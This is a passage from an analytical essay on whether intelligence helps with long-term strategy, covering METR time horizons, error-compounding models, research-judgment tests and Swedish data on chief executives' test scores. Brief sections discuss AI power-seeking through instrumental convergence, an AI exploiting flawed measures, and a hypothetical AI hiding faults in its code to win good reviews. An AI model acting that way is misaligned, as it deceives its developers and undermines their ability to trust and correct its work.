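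In the models tested, reasoning in writing before answering kept earlier errors from causing later ones. At turn 100, versions of Qwen3 trained to reason this way were equally accurate whether the record of earlier answers was correct or full of errors. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the errors didn't spread.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words' values each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models managed at most six words. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Applying the formula to these results gives an error rate of about one in 1,900 steps for Claude 4 Sonnet and one in 9,750 for GPT-5. An accuracy advantage of about 0.04 percentage points per step therefore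 let GPT-5 handle about five times as many words.

Adding up a list is an unusual long task because a hundred assistants could each add part of it and then combine their subtotals. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the single-turn version could in theory be done in parallel, and that success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. But they also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which AI agents shop online.

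### How long a task AI can finish

Models released since then have made most of their visible progress on longer and more varied work. The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it has an even chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert needs, so a model may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. "Horizon" here refers to an amount of work and has little to do with how far ahead the consequences of that work lie.

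METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It has a model try each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results. METR leaves out work that people could easily divide up. For example, it counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system may count as a long task, because each fix reveals problems that people can understand only if they know what has already been tried.

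*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon measure and reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's estimates: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the Claude Opus 4.6 estimate was 5 to 66 hours.

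Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Estimates for later models therefore require extrapolation. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated from Anthropic's own index of its models' abilities and estimated 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models.

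The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the times humans take to complete tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work. METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models see poorly.

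Ordinary work inside AI companies is harder than METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the companies' own data to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after adjusting for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. On METR's tasks, the comparable figure for Claude Mythos Preview was 4 hours.

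OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also allows a rough test of the horizon claim on real work. It estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The newer agents improved by about the same number of percentage points on both, but their relative improvement was larger on the longer tasks, where success rose 2.7-fold, than on the shorter ones, where it doubled.

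This is evidence against the horizon claim for work of up to a day, although the mix of tasks and the way researchers used the agents may also have changed over those months. It doesn't show what happens over years. METR (2026) noted in March that none of its tasks took more than 30 hours, which is less than one working week.

### A constant rate of failure

The growth in time horizons would be easy to explain if long tasks were chains like the one in the formula. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model of this kind in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

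2^(−t/T)

where T is the agent's half-life, the same quantity as METR's 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for greater reliability. For 80% success, the length is about a third of the half-life, and for 99% it is about one-seventieth. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours would complete 80% of tasks lasting 5 hours, but would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. An employer who can't tolerate failures would therefore get far less use out of the agent than its 16-hour half-life suggests.

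Ord's model fitted METR's original data fairly well for AI agents. People's success rates fell more slowly than the model predicts as tasks got longer, and Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their own mistakes. METR later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks and 50% of the time on tasks four times as long, at 16 hours. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they are roughly compatible with the model.

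Other evidence fits Ord's model less well. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. METR estimated its half-life at the time as 2 hours 17 minutes. With that half-life, Ord's model gives at most a 7% chance that six tries at such a task will all succeed, and a similar limit for six failures. Most of the variation must have come from differences between tasks rather than from bad luck during a task.

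*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming any simple relation between a task's length and its difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. If the failure rate per minute were constant, an agent that completes 95% of two-minute tasks would complete only 46% of half-hour ones.

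OpenAI's figures depart from the model in the same direction. The four-to-eight-hour tasks are about twice as long as the two-to-four-hour tasks, so under the model, an October success rate of 46% on the shorter ones implies about 21% on the longer ones. The agents completed 35%.

A mixture of tasks could produce this pattern. Suppose an agent always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at others, and the ones it fails are more common among long tasks. Its average success rate will fall with length even though it never makes a random slip. To complete longer tasks, it would have to learn something new, such as how to launch a training run, because it has no slips to reduce. The kind of work made a large difference at OpenAI, where agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involved launching them.

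Growing time horizons are good evidence that better models can do longer tasks, but weaker evidence that compounding reliability is the reason.

### Mistakes at the first step

Some steps in a task also matter far more than others, which a chain of equal steps leaves out. Wang and colleagues had a small language model follow links through a network of facts, and looked for "myopic traps", links that seemed best at the time but led away from the answer. The version that judged one step at a time often chose these traps at the outset. When the researchers forced the model into a trap, that version failed, and so did the versions that looked further ahead.

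After a wrong turn, the step-by-step version rarely recovered. Wang and colleagues also tried beam search, which keeps several promising routes open. This delayed the fatal error but seldom prevented it, because the program still ranked routes by how good they looked so far. A version that tried out where each link led made its first mistake later and recovered more often.

Nothing in this setting was random, so the failures came from the method of choosing. Wang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the loss from such a method can be arbitrarily large. For example, one link might score 5 now and lead to nothing more, while another scores 1 now and leads to a reward of 1,000. An agent that compares only the immediate scores picks the first link and misses the reward. Raising the reward to a million would increase its loss without changing its choice. Keeping two routes open doesn't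 help if two dead ends both score higher at first than the route to the reward. Looking one step ahead is enough in this example, but more distant rewards may require a deeper search.

The researchers then built a planner that simulates several possible futures, uses the results to choose its next action, and plans again after taking it. With this planner, a model with 8 billion parameters often outperformed GPT-4o, a much stronger model that reasoned step by step, so better planning can more than make up for a weaker model.

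Today's reasoning models may still be able to plan. The detailed diagnosis used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and equated reasoning with choosing whatever scores best at the next step. A model that writes thousands of words before acting can describe what each option would lead to and compare the results, which is a form of looking ahead.

### From long tasks to long-term strategy

The formula assumes that the agent knows the steps, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the whole task. Strategy differs from these assumptions in ways that both weaken and strengthen the case for intelligence.

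Small gains in reliability matter less when an agent can detect and correct its mistakes. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and the agent can tell at once whether a step has worked and repeat it if it hasn't. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its attempts will need about 111 attempts to finish, and one that succeeds at 99% will need about 101. Both always finish, and the better agent is only about 10% faster. If they couldn't check and repeat steps, the first would almost never finish and the second would finish 37% of the time. Companies use tests, audits and second opinions for this reason, so that fallible people can complete long projects.

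An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but catches and corrects nine out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1% and can complete chains ten times as long. Noticing mistakes also takes ability, and checks work only where a mistake shows up in time and someone can undo it. A firm can correct a faulty invoice the next day, but it can't easily move a factory built in the wrong country.

Reliable execution can also make better strategies available. In a project with 200 steps and no chance to correct mistakes, a team that gets 99% of steps right will succeed 13% of the time, and a team that gets 99.9% right will succeed 82% of the time. The first team would be wise to choose a simpler plan. Barak and Edelman argue that elaborate plans gain little over simple ones in an unpredictable world, but some elaborate plans fail because people make mistakes in carrying them out. An AI that made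 fewer mistakes could attempt more of these plans.

Small gains in reliability lengthen tasks greatly only when p, the chance of getting each step right, is already high, so strategic judgement may not compound in the same way. Raising the chance of a correct decision from 60% to 70% increases the number of decisions a strategist can make in a row, with an even chance of getting them all right, from about 1.4 to 1.9. If prediction errors grow so fast that nobody can be right about a market more than 70% of the time, that number stays below two, however intelligent the strategist is.

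*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update, which adds longer and more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. METR's researchers found none of the designs clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test takes far less than ten years, so the difficulty seems to come more from the lack of an automatic check than from the length of the work.

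The reliability argument is therefore strongest for execution, and for planning when the agent knows what its actions will do. Barak and Edelman had already accepted that AI would be very useful once somebody had set the strategy. The human chief executive in their example could use the same reliable agents as her all-AI rival.

Choosing the right aim is a separate problem. If a plan has a probability g of being the right one, and success also requires all n steps to work, the chance of success is g × p^n. Suppose a company has a 20-step plan to enter a new market, and a 30% chance that customers there want its product. Raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of success from 24.5% to 29.4%, but even flawless execution can't raise it above 30%. To exceed that limit, the company needs to get better at judging which markets to enter, and it may have to wait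 years to find out whether each judgement was right.

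## Choosing goals when results come late

Deciding which market to enter is goal setting, the part of strategy where Barak and Edelman are most doubtful about AI. It is also the hardest part to study because results take a long time to arrive and people disagree about what makes a goal good.

### Final ends and intermediate goals

Suppose one founder wants to build the largest firm in her industry, and another wants to keep two hundred people employed in her home town. Each founder's goal is a final end, meaning she wants it for its own sake. If the first firm grows to ten times the size of the second, the first founder has done better only by her own standard, which doesn't show that she chose the better goal.

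David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason cannot supply final ends. We can use reason to learn what is true and what causes what, but a fact moves us to act only if we already want something. Hume allowed that reason can correct a desire that rests on a false belief, such as fear of a danger that doesn't exist, and can show that the means someone has chosen won't work. If neither mistake is present, he thought, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger.

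If Hume is right, it makes little sense to ask about returns to intelligence in choosing final ends. Some philosophers disagree. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday, and argued that this indifference is irrational. If Parfit is right, a more intelligent agent might choose better ends, but nobody could measure the improvement without first agreeing on a standard.

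The contest between the AI-run firm and the human-run firm avoids this problem because we can assume that both want the highest market value in ten years. There is then a right answer to whether they should seek market share or profit first, even if nobody knows it. Market share is an intermediate goal, one a firm pursues because it leads to something else, and intelligence can help a firm choose such goals.

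### Why intermediate goals are hard to judge

An intermediate goal is easiest to judge when the problem stays the same while people work on it. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that public policy problems rarely stay the same. They called these problems "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones such as chess problems and equations.

"Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning" uses poverty as an example. If poverty means low income, a planner has to ask what causes it. If the cause is a lack of skills, the problem includes schools, and if poor health keeps children from learning, it also includes medical care. Each possible explanation suggests a different goal, so the planner can't finish defining the problem before she starts choosing solutions.

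Rittel and Webber also thought that there is no final test of a solution to a wicked problem, because a policy's effects continue for decades and later effects may outweigh early ones. Planners can't practise either, since they can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily remove it. Intelligent goal setting is therefore hard to recognise, but it can still be useful. For example, a more intelligent planner might notice sooner that a skills shortage is caused by poor health.

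In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Charles Lindblom proposed a way to manage without much foresight. He observed that officials usually compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, adopt one, see what happens and adjust. They seldom list all their values and compare every possible policy against them. Officials know roughly what a small change will do because they have seen similar ones, and they can correct a mistake before it does much harm.

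They also don't need to agree on ends. In Lindblom's example, liberals in the US Congress supported extending old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger welfare state, while conservatives supported it because it would reduce unions' demands for private pensions.

If Lindblom is right that good policy comes from small adjustments, a planner who can see ten years ahead is less useful than one might expect. However, AI should be good at making those adjustments. Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that Lindblom's method works only where present policies are tolerable and the problem changes slowly. A country facing a new kind of weapon, for example, has no satisfactory policy to adjust.

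A planner who takes small steps also needs a way to tell whether each one went in the right direction. Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two AI researchers, argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that judging a step by whether it brought the planner closer to the objective is often misleading when the objective is ambitious, because the steps that lead there don't resemble it. For example, early computers used vacuum tubes, but the inventors of the vacuum tube weren't trying to build a computer.

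Their best-known experiment, published in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), used simulated robots in a maze, each controlled by a small neural network. An evolutionary program tested many networks, kept the highest-scoring ones and made slightly altered copies of them. In the ordinary version, robots scored higher for finishing closer to the goal, measured in a straight line. In the other version, which Lehman and Stanley called novelty search, robots scored higher for finishing further from where other robots had ended up, and their distance from the goal didn't affect the score.

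The harder maze had dead ends that were close to the goal but walled off from it. A robot had to move away from the goal first to get through, and the ordinary version penalised that. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for the ordinary version and 4 for a version that selected robots at random.

The objective-based search failed because straight-line distance was a bad measure of progress. Anyone with a map could have measured the distance along the corridors instead, which would have guided the search well. So the experiment is most relevant to planners who have no map and can't get one. Novelty search also struggled when Lehman and Stanley opened the maze's outer wall. Robots could then keep finishing in new places by wandering off into empty space, and only about one run in twenty solved the maze. Somebody has to decide which kinds of novelty are worth pursuing,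 and that may take intelligence.

### Goals that serve almost any end

Some intermediate goals are easy to choose because they help with nearly everything. Money, knowledge, allies and open options help both a founder who wants to build the largest firm and one who wants to keep her town employed. Bostrom calls this "instrumental convergence", and it is one reason people worry that AIs with very different final goals might all try to gain power.

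Suppose a firm can sign an exclusive contract that leads to one outcome, or stay independent and choose later among three others. If we know nothing about the owner's preferences among the four outcomes, there is a three in four chance that staying independent keeps her favourite available. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) that, in many simple environments, keeping more options available is the best policy for most goals an agent could have. Their theorems assume an agent that plans perfectly, so they don't show what any actual AI will do.

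Staying flexible also has drawbacks. A firm that holds cash in case an opportunity arises earns little on it, and a supplier may offer good terms only to a buyer who commits. The three-in-four argument is most useful to an owner who doesn't yet know what she wants.

Choosing goals such as building up cash and hiring good engineers takes little foresight. Any chief executive knows that her firm needs both, and an AI a thousand times more intelligent would probably agree. The AI could gain its advantage by pursuing these goals better, through thousands of pricing decisions, sales calls and product improvements whose results arrive within weeks. It might then build a long-term lead without a better long-term strategy. The unpredictability of the distant future may therefore not keep AI in check, although a human-led firm would also have AI for its short-term work.

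### Learning from rare and late results

An AI might learn to choose less obvious goals by trying many and seeing which worked. Barak and Edelman think this gets much harder as results take longer to arrive. They consider a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour according to the reward it receives. If the reward comes only after H steps, and each step has some chance of leading to a dead end, the chance of receiving a useful signal falls exponentially with H.

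If each step has probability q of leading to a dead end, an attempt reaches a reward H steps away with probability (1 − q)^H, so the agent needs an average of 1/(1 − q)^H attempts per success.

| Steps before the reward | Attempts per success when q is 10% | Attempts per success when q is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 194 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 37,600 | 2.7 |
| 200 | 1.4 billion | 7.5 |

If each step has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, training on 200-step tasks is hopeless because almost no attempt succeeds. At 1%, more than one attempt in eight succeeds. The success rate falls exponentially with the number of steps in both cases, but this matters far less to an agent that is already competent when this kind of training begins. Models that make fewer mistakes per step can therefore learn from more distant rewards.

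Planners also can't tell from a success alone which steps contributed to it. Barak and Edelman point out that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, had few legal moves to choose from and could return to an earlier position to try another one. A firm can't go back several years to test whether entering a different market would have worked better.

One reader who replied to Barak and Edelman mentioned a milder view, that the resources needed for training grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. This would be true if each attempt gave a usable result but took longer to complete. A task ten times as long would then take ten times the resources to learn, which is a large increase but far from exponential.

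Doing each step well does not shorten the wait for results, though, and this affects people too. A leader who spends forty years carrying out ten-year strategies one after another sees four results. Suppose good strategists choose correctly 60% of the time and ordinary ones 50%. With a one-sided test at the 5% significance level, we would need about 150 results to have an 80% chance of telling a good strategist from an ordinary one, which would take 1,500 years at one result per decade.

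In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times, 2026), Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, argues that intelligence has limited power because some feedback is slow. He says AI has done best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where feedback is quick and clear. Cancer research is harder because living systems can take years to respond to an experiment. Mukunda grants that intelligence might improve a researcher's hit rate, but says it can't remove the delay.

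However, a better hit rate helps most when people get few attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, four attempts give a 34% chance of at least one success, and doubling the hit rate to 20% raises this to 59%. With forty attempts, the chance is already 98.5% at the lower hit rate, so doubling it adds little. Slow feedback leaves time for few attempts, which makes good judgment more valuable but also harder to acquire. It is unclear whether an AI could acquire it without waiting for hundreds of ten-year results.

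### Ways around the delay

Many long tasks produce useful signals well before they end. The Wright brothers, Mukunda's own example, beat a rival who had government funding and an engine four times as powerful as theirs. They tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel, which taught them much of what they needed to know before they risked a flight.

Barak expects AI to handle long tasks in a similar way. In the discussion of the essay he wrote with Edelman, he predicted that a self-driving car would cross the United States by completing many short drives that it had learned separately, and that nobody would train it by rewarding it only when it reached Los Angeles. He also expects companies to manage AI software developers through simple measures, such as how fast a website loads.

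He also suggested defining a purely long-term strategy as one that we can't explain as progress on any combination of things we can measure in the short term. The dispute partly depends on how many good strategies fit this definition. If few do, late rewards are a minor obstacle for AI, but a human with short-term AI tools can also find most of the good strategies. If many do, AI will have trouble learning them by trial and error, though people will too.

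Early measures can mislead, as straight-line distance misled the robots in the maze. Barak noted that an AI which tries hard to maximise an approximate measure tends to find the cases where the measure is wrong. An alternative is for an overseer to judge each step by its likely long-term effects. On the podcast AXRP (2025), the AI safety researcher David Lindner explained that a reward for outcomes is often zero for intermediate plans, because the agent hasn't achieved anything yet. A reward for approval can arrive immediately, but the agent then learns what its overseer believes about the future, so its training is limited by the overseer's foresight.

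Companies may also correct an AI for problems found months later, and one reader warned Barak and Edelman that this could give a long-term goal to an AI meant only for short tasks. Suppose an AI hides faults in its code to get good reviews on the first day. If its developers find the faults later and train it against hiding them, it may learn to stop, or it may learn the long-term goal of hiding faults so well that nobody ever finds them. Edelman replied that businesses would notice the damage unless the AI was extremely good at covering it up.

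Another reply is that long-range planning is mostly ordinary reasoning applied to questions about the distant future. In a LessWrong exchange from *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Sam Marks told Edelman that writing a long-term plan is a short-term task. Developers could train a model to imitate plans that people have written, labeled to show which are good, without waiting for a reward. Edelman found this an interesting middle ground, since the reward would depend on predicted consequences rather than actual ones.

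Marks claimed only that such a model could plausibly plan as well as a human expert. To do better, it would need labels more reliable than experts' opinions, and for ten-year plans these have to come from the plans' results. Reasoning might still take the model beyond what experts know, as when a mathematician proves something no teacher knew. A reader who defended the view that most planning is ordinary reasoning admitted to Barak and Edelman that forming new concepts, or coming to understand a field deeply, might require learning over longer periods.

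Language models can also learn how long-term decisions turn out without waiting for the results, because histories, biographies and company reports describe both. Barak and Edelman estimated that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) a year, and that a future AI would train on about a trillion. That is 500,000 years of the worker's intake, although their essay says 5 million. They used the comparison to argue that AI will acquire most of its abilities in training rather than on the job. It also means that a model trains on accounts of far more completed strategies than any leader could experience. But these accounts are biased, because people write more about firms that succeeded than about firms that did the same things and failed. They also can't show what would have happened if a firm had chosen differently.

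Copies of one AI could add to this record by pooling their experience. If a thousand copies each ran a firm, their developers could collect a thousand ten-year results in a decade and train the next version on all of them. But these results wouldn't be independent, since the firms would face the same recessions and the copies would tend to make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two firms' results were 0.1, a thousand firms would provide about as much information about average performance as ten independent ones. The developers could learn more by comparing copies that pursued different strategies in the same economy, because a recession would affect them all. They would still have to wait ten years, and the lessons might be out of date by then.

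### Research judgment as a test

Scientific research offers a way to test goal setting without waiting so long. A researcher decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, and the results arrive in hours or days. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models and human experts make these decisions.

They created eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. To separate judgment from programming skill, they had each participant describe experiments in words, and the same AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, coded and ran the experiments. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100 AI chip, or after five days in total.

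Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, at least two for each problem, and paid them to read up on the field first. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. The best expert attempt on each problem became the baseline. If a model needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours, it is twice as efficient.

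Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. As in chess, the speed of progress depends on the scale used to measure it. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

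This is good evidence that AI can choose intermediate steps better than capable people when it gets frequent feedback. But scoring a result usually took less than ten minutes, and ten years is about 730 times as long as five days. Still, newer models make better use of their time. GPT-5 improved its result after the first 30 hours of computing in only 21% of attempts, while the more recent Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 43%.

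Jaffe and Sherburn also tested two models on four of the problems without showing them any scores. They told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the test doesn't show whether they would have fared any better than the models if the scores had been hidden from them too.

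Claude Opus 5.0 was 8 times as efficient as Claude Opus 4.5 with the scores and about 9.5 times as efficient without them, so better judgment does not appear to have been worth less without clear feedback. When the scores were missing, both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing what to measure is a form of goal setting, and the more capable model seems to have been better at it here.

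The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check a result. This weakness could hurt long-term strategy, where results are few and luck plays a large part.

TasteVal also doesn't test the ability to choose problems worth solving, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of good research judgment. Every participant received a problem that someone else had chosen. A scientist deciding which field to spend twenty years on has to choose for herself, usually without a score that arrives in ten minutes.

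## Cognitive ability among human leaders

Chief executives and politicians set long-term goals as part of their jobs, so their test scores offer some evidence on how much intelligence helps. Barak and Edelman argue that if leading well depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population in tests of that ability, about three standard deviations above the average. Real leaders score well below this.

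### Scores from Swedish conscription

The best data come from Sweden, where the army used to test nearly every young man. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) matched the results to the men's later occupations. Most men took the test at 18, before university. It covered inductive, verbal, spatial and technical problems and gave a score from 1 to 9, with an average of 5.1 and a standard deviation of 1.9. The table gives average scores for men in each occupation in 2011, with Barak and Edelman's conversion into standard deviations.

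| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the population average |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

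Barak and Edelman point out that the people who make the longest-term decisions score lower in cognitive ability than doctors and lawyers, although heads of large firms earn about three times as much as doctors.

However, the test could not have measured leaders at three standard deviations above the average. Its top score of 9 covers the best 4% of men and is only about two standard deviations above the average, so even a profession drawn entirely from the top 0.1% would score about +2. The average for large-firm CEOs is still far below that.

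The comparison with doctors is also limited, because their high scores may reflect how people enter medicine as much as what the work requires. Medical schools choose students largely by school grades, which depend heavily on the abilities that the army tested, while future chief executives go through no comparable admissions process.

Among leaders, cognitive ability scores rise with responsibility. Town councillors average 5.9, mayors 6.2 and members of parliament 6.4, and chief executives of larger firms score higher than those of smaller ones. If intelligence mattered less for bigger and longer-term decisions, one might expect scores to fall instead. But large firms can also choose from more candidates, so they may hire people who are better in every respect, including in traits that hardly affect the job.

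The gap between politicians and business leaders depends on the year. When Dal Bó and colleagues combined the elections from 1991 to 2010, members of parliament averaged 0.84 standard deviations above the population average in cognitive ability, about the same as the CEOs of large firms in 2011.

### Firm size, pay and performance

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same army records to study chief executives in more detail. The data cover 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. They include each man's cognitive score, his height and a psychologist's rating of his noncognitive ability, which included persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

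Adams and colleagues counted a firm as large if it had assets of more than 10 billion kronor, or about 1.3 billion dollars. The median chief executive of a large firm scored higher than 83% of the population in cognitive ability and 92% in noncognitive ability, and was taller than 74%. When they combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted who became a chief executive, he ranked above 95% of the population. Noncognitive ability got 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%.

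At those weights, an extra centimetre of height improved a man's chances as much as an extra 0.9 IQ points did. Unless taller people plan better, firms were selecting partly for something other than strategic skill.

Pay rose with intelligence among the chief executives. Among men of the same height and noncognitive ability, one standard deviation more cognitive ability went with about 13% higher pay. Roughly half of this was because more intelligent men ran larger firms. Adams and colleagues also checked whether the benefit faded among the brightest by splitting the men with the top score into four groups, each representing about 1% of the population. A straight line still fitted the logarithm of pay well, meaning that each step in ability went with about the same percentage increase in pay, and so a larger increase in kronor.

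Still, cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height together explained only about 9% of the variation in chief executives' pay and 7% in firm size. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of these traits than the median chief executive of a large firm. About a third of those men whose occupation was known worked in corporate management, so lack of interest in business can't be the only reason they weren't running large firms.

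Pay also reflects what boards value, which may differ from what makes a firm succeed. To measure firm performance more directly, Adams and colleagues followed 1,683 executives who had led at least two firms and estimated the effect each carried from one firm to the next. The traits explained almost none of the differences in investment, borrowing or profitability. Firms led by more intelligent executives had slightly lower operating profits, though this may be because struggling firms look for more capable leaders.

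Swedish chief executives might also differ from those elsewhere. Adams and colleagues cite an estimate by the psychologist Jonathan Wai that 38.6% of the chief executives of America's 500 largest firms attended universities whose entry requirements probably put them in the top 1% of ability. In Sweden, only 17% of the chief executives of large firms were in the top 4%. But Wai inferred ability from where people studied, which also depends on family money and connections. Adams and colleagues doubt that the pattern would look very different in other countries, because Sweden has many world-class companies and the state owns few of its large ones.

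### What a weak correlation predicts

Leaders may have only moderately high intelligence scores even if more intelligence helps at every level. Suppose suitability for running a large firm, which combines everything boards want, is normally distributed, as height roughly is. If firms hire exactly the most suitable 0.1% of people, the least suitable person hired is 3.09 standard deviations above the population average, and the average hire is 3.37 standard deviations above it.

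If the correlation between intelligence and suitability is r, the people hired will have a mean intelligence r × 3.37 standard deviations above average. When r is 0.25, that is 0.84 standard deviations, almost exactly the figure for large firms in Dal Bó and colleagues' data.

In this example, returns to intelligence never diminish. Suitability S is

S = 0.25 × I + 0.97 × X

where I is intelligence and X is everything else, both measured in standard deviations and unrelated to each other. One more standard deviation of intelligence adds 0.25 to suitability, whether a person starts at −1 or at +5. Leaders have only moderately high scores because X counts for more and because people who are extreme in both are very rare. For their mean intelligence to reach +3, the correlation would have to be about 0.9, which would leave little room for charisma, experience or luck.

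One reader made the same point to Barak and Edelman without the arithmetic. The reader argued that if chief executives need intelligence, charisma, emotional perceptiveness and luck, most will be moderately intelligent, because the most brilliant people are no more likely than others to have the other three qualities.

Adams and colleagues' figures allow a further test. The 1.27 million men in their population could hypothetically be ranked by suitability, with the 148 largest firms going to the top 148 men, the next 672 firms to the next 672, and so on. A correlation of 0.266 between suitability and cognitive score reproduces the scores of the first group, and we can use the same correlation to predict those of the other three.

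| Firm's assets in kronor | Chief executives | Predicted mean intelligence | Actual mean intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10 billion | 148 | +1.04 | +1.04 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 672 | +0.90 | +0.88 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 3,266 | +0.78 | +0.75 |
| Under 100 million | 21,937 | +0.61 | +0.45 |

The predictions are close except for the smallest firms. Founders and heirs run many of those, and they didn't have to compete with the rest of the country for the job. So the average scores are about what we would expect if intelligence had a modest and constant effect on who gets to lead.

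The spread of scores fits the example less well. With the same correlation, about 12% of the large-firm chiefs should have scored below the 46th percentile of the population, but only 5% did. About 23% should have scored in the top 4%, but 17% did. Large firms have fewer chiefs at both extremes than the example predicts. One explanation is that intelligence matters a lot up to some level and less beyond it, which would be diminishing returns. Another is that most large firms want a university degree, which excludes many low scorers, while medicine and science attract many of the highest. With only 148 men, chance may also explain part of the difference.

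The example also assumes that everyone is a candidate, although many people would refuse the job, and that boards can recognise suitability. If the boards' judgement had a correlation of only 0.5 with true suitability, the people they hired would average +1.68 in suitability instead of +3.37. If the boards' errors were also unrelated to intelligence, intelligence would need a correlation of 0.5 with true suitability, twice as high as before, to produce the same intelligence scores. So if boards are bad at choosing leaders, intelligence may matter more than their choices suggest.

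Low average scores therefore can't show that returns to intelligence diminish, but they do suggest that much besides test intelligence determines who becomes a leader.

### The dispute over chief executives' IQ

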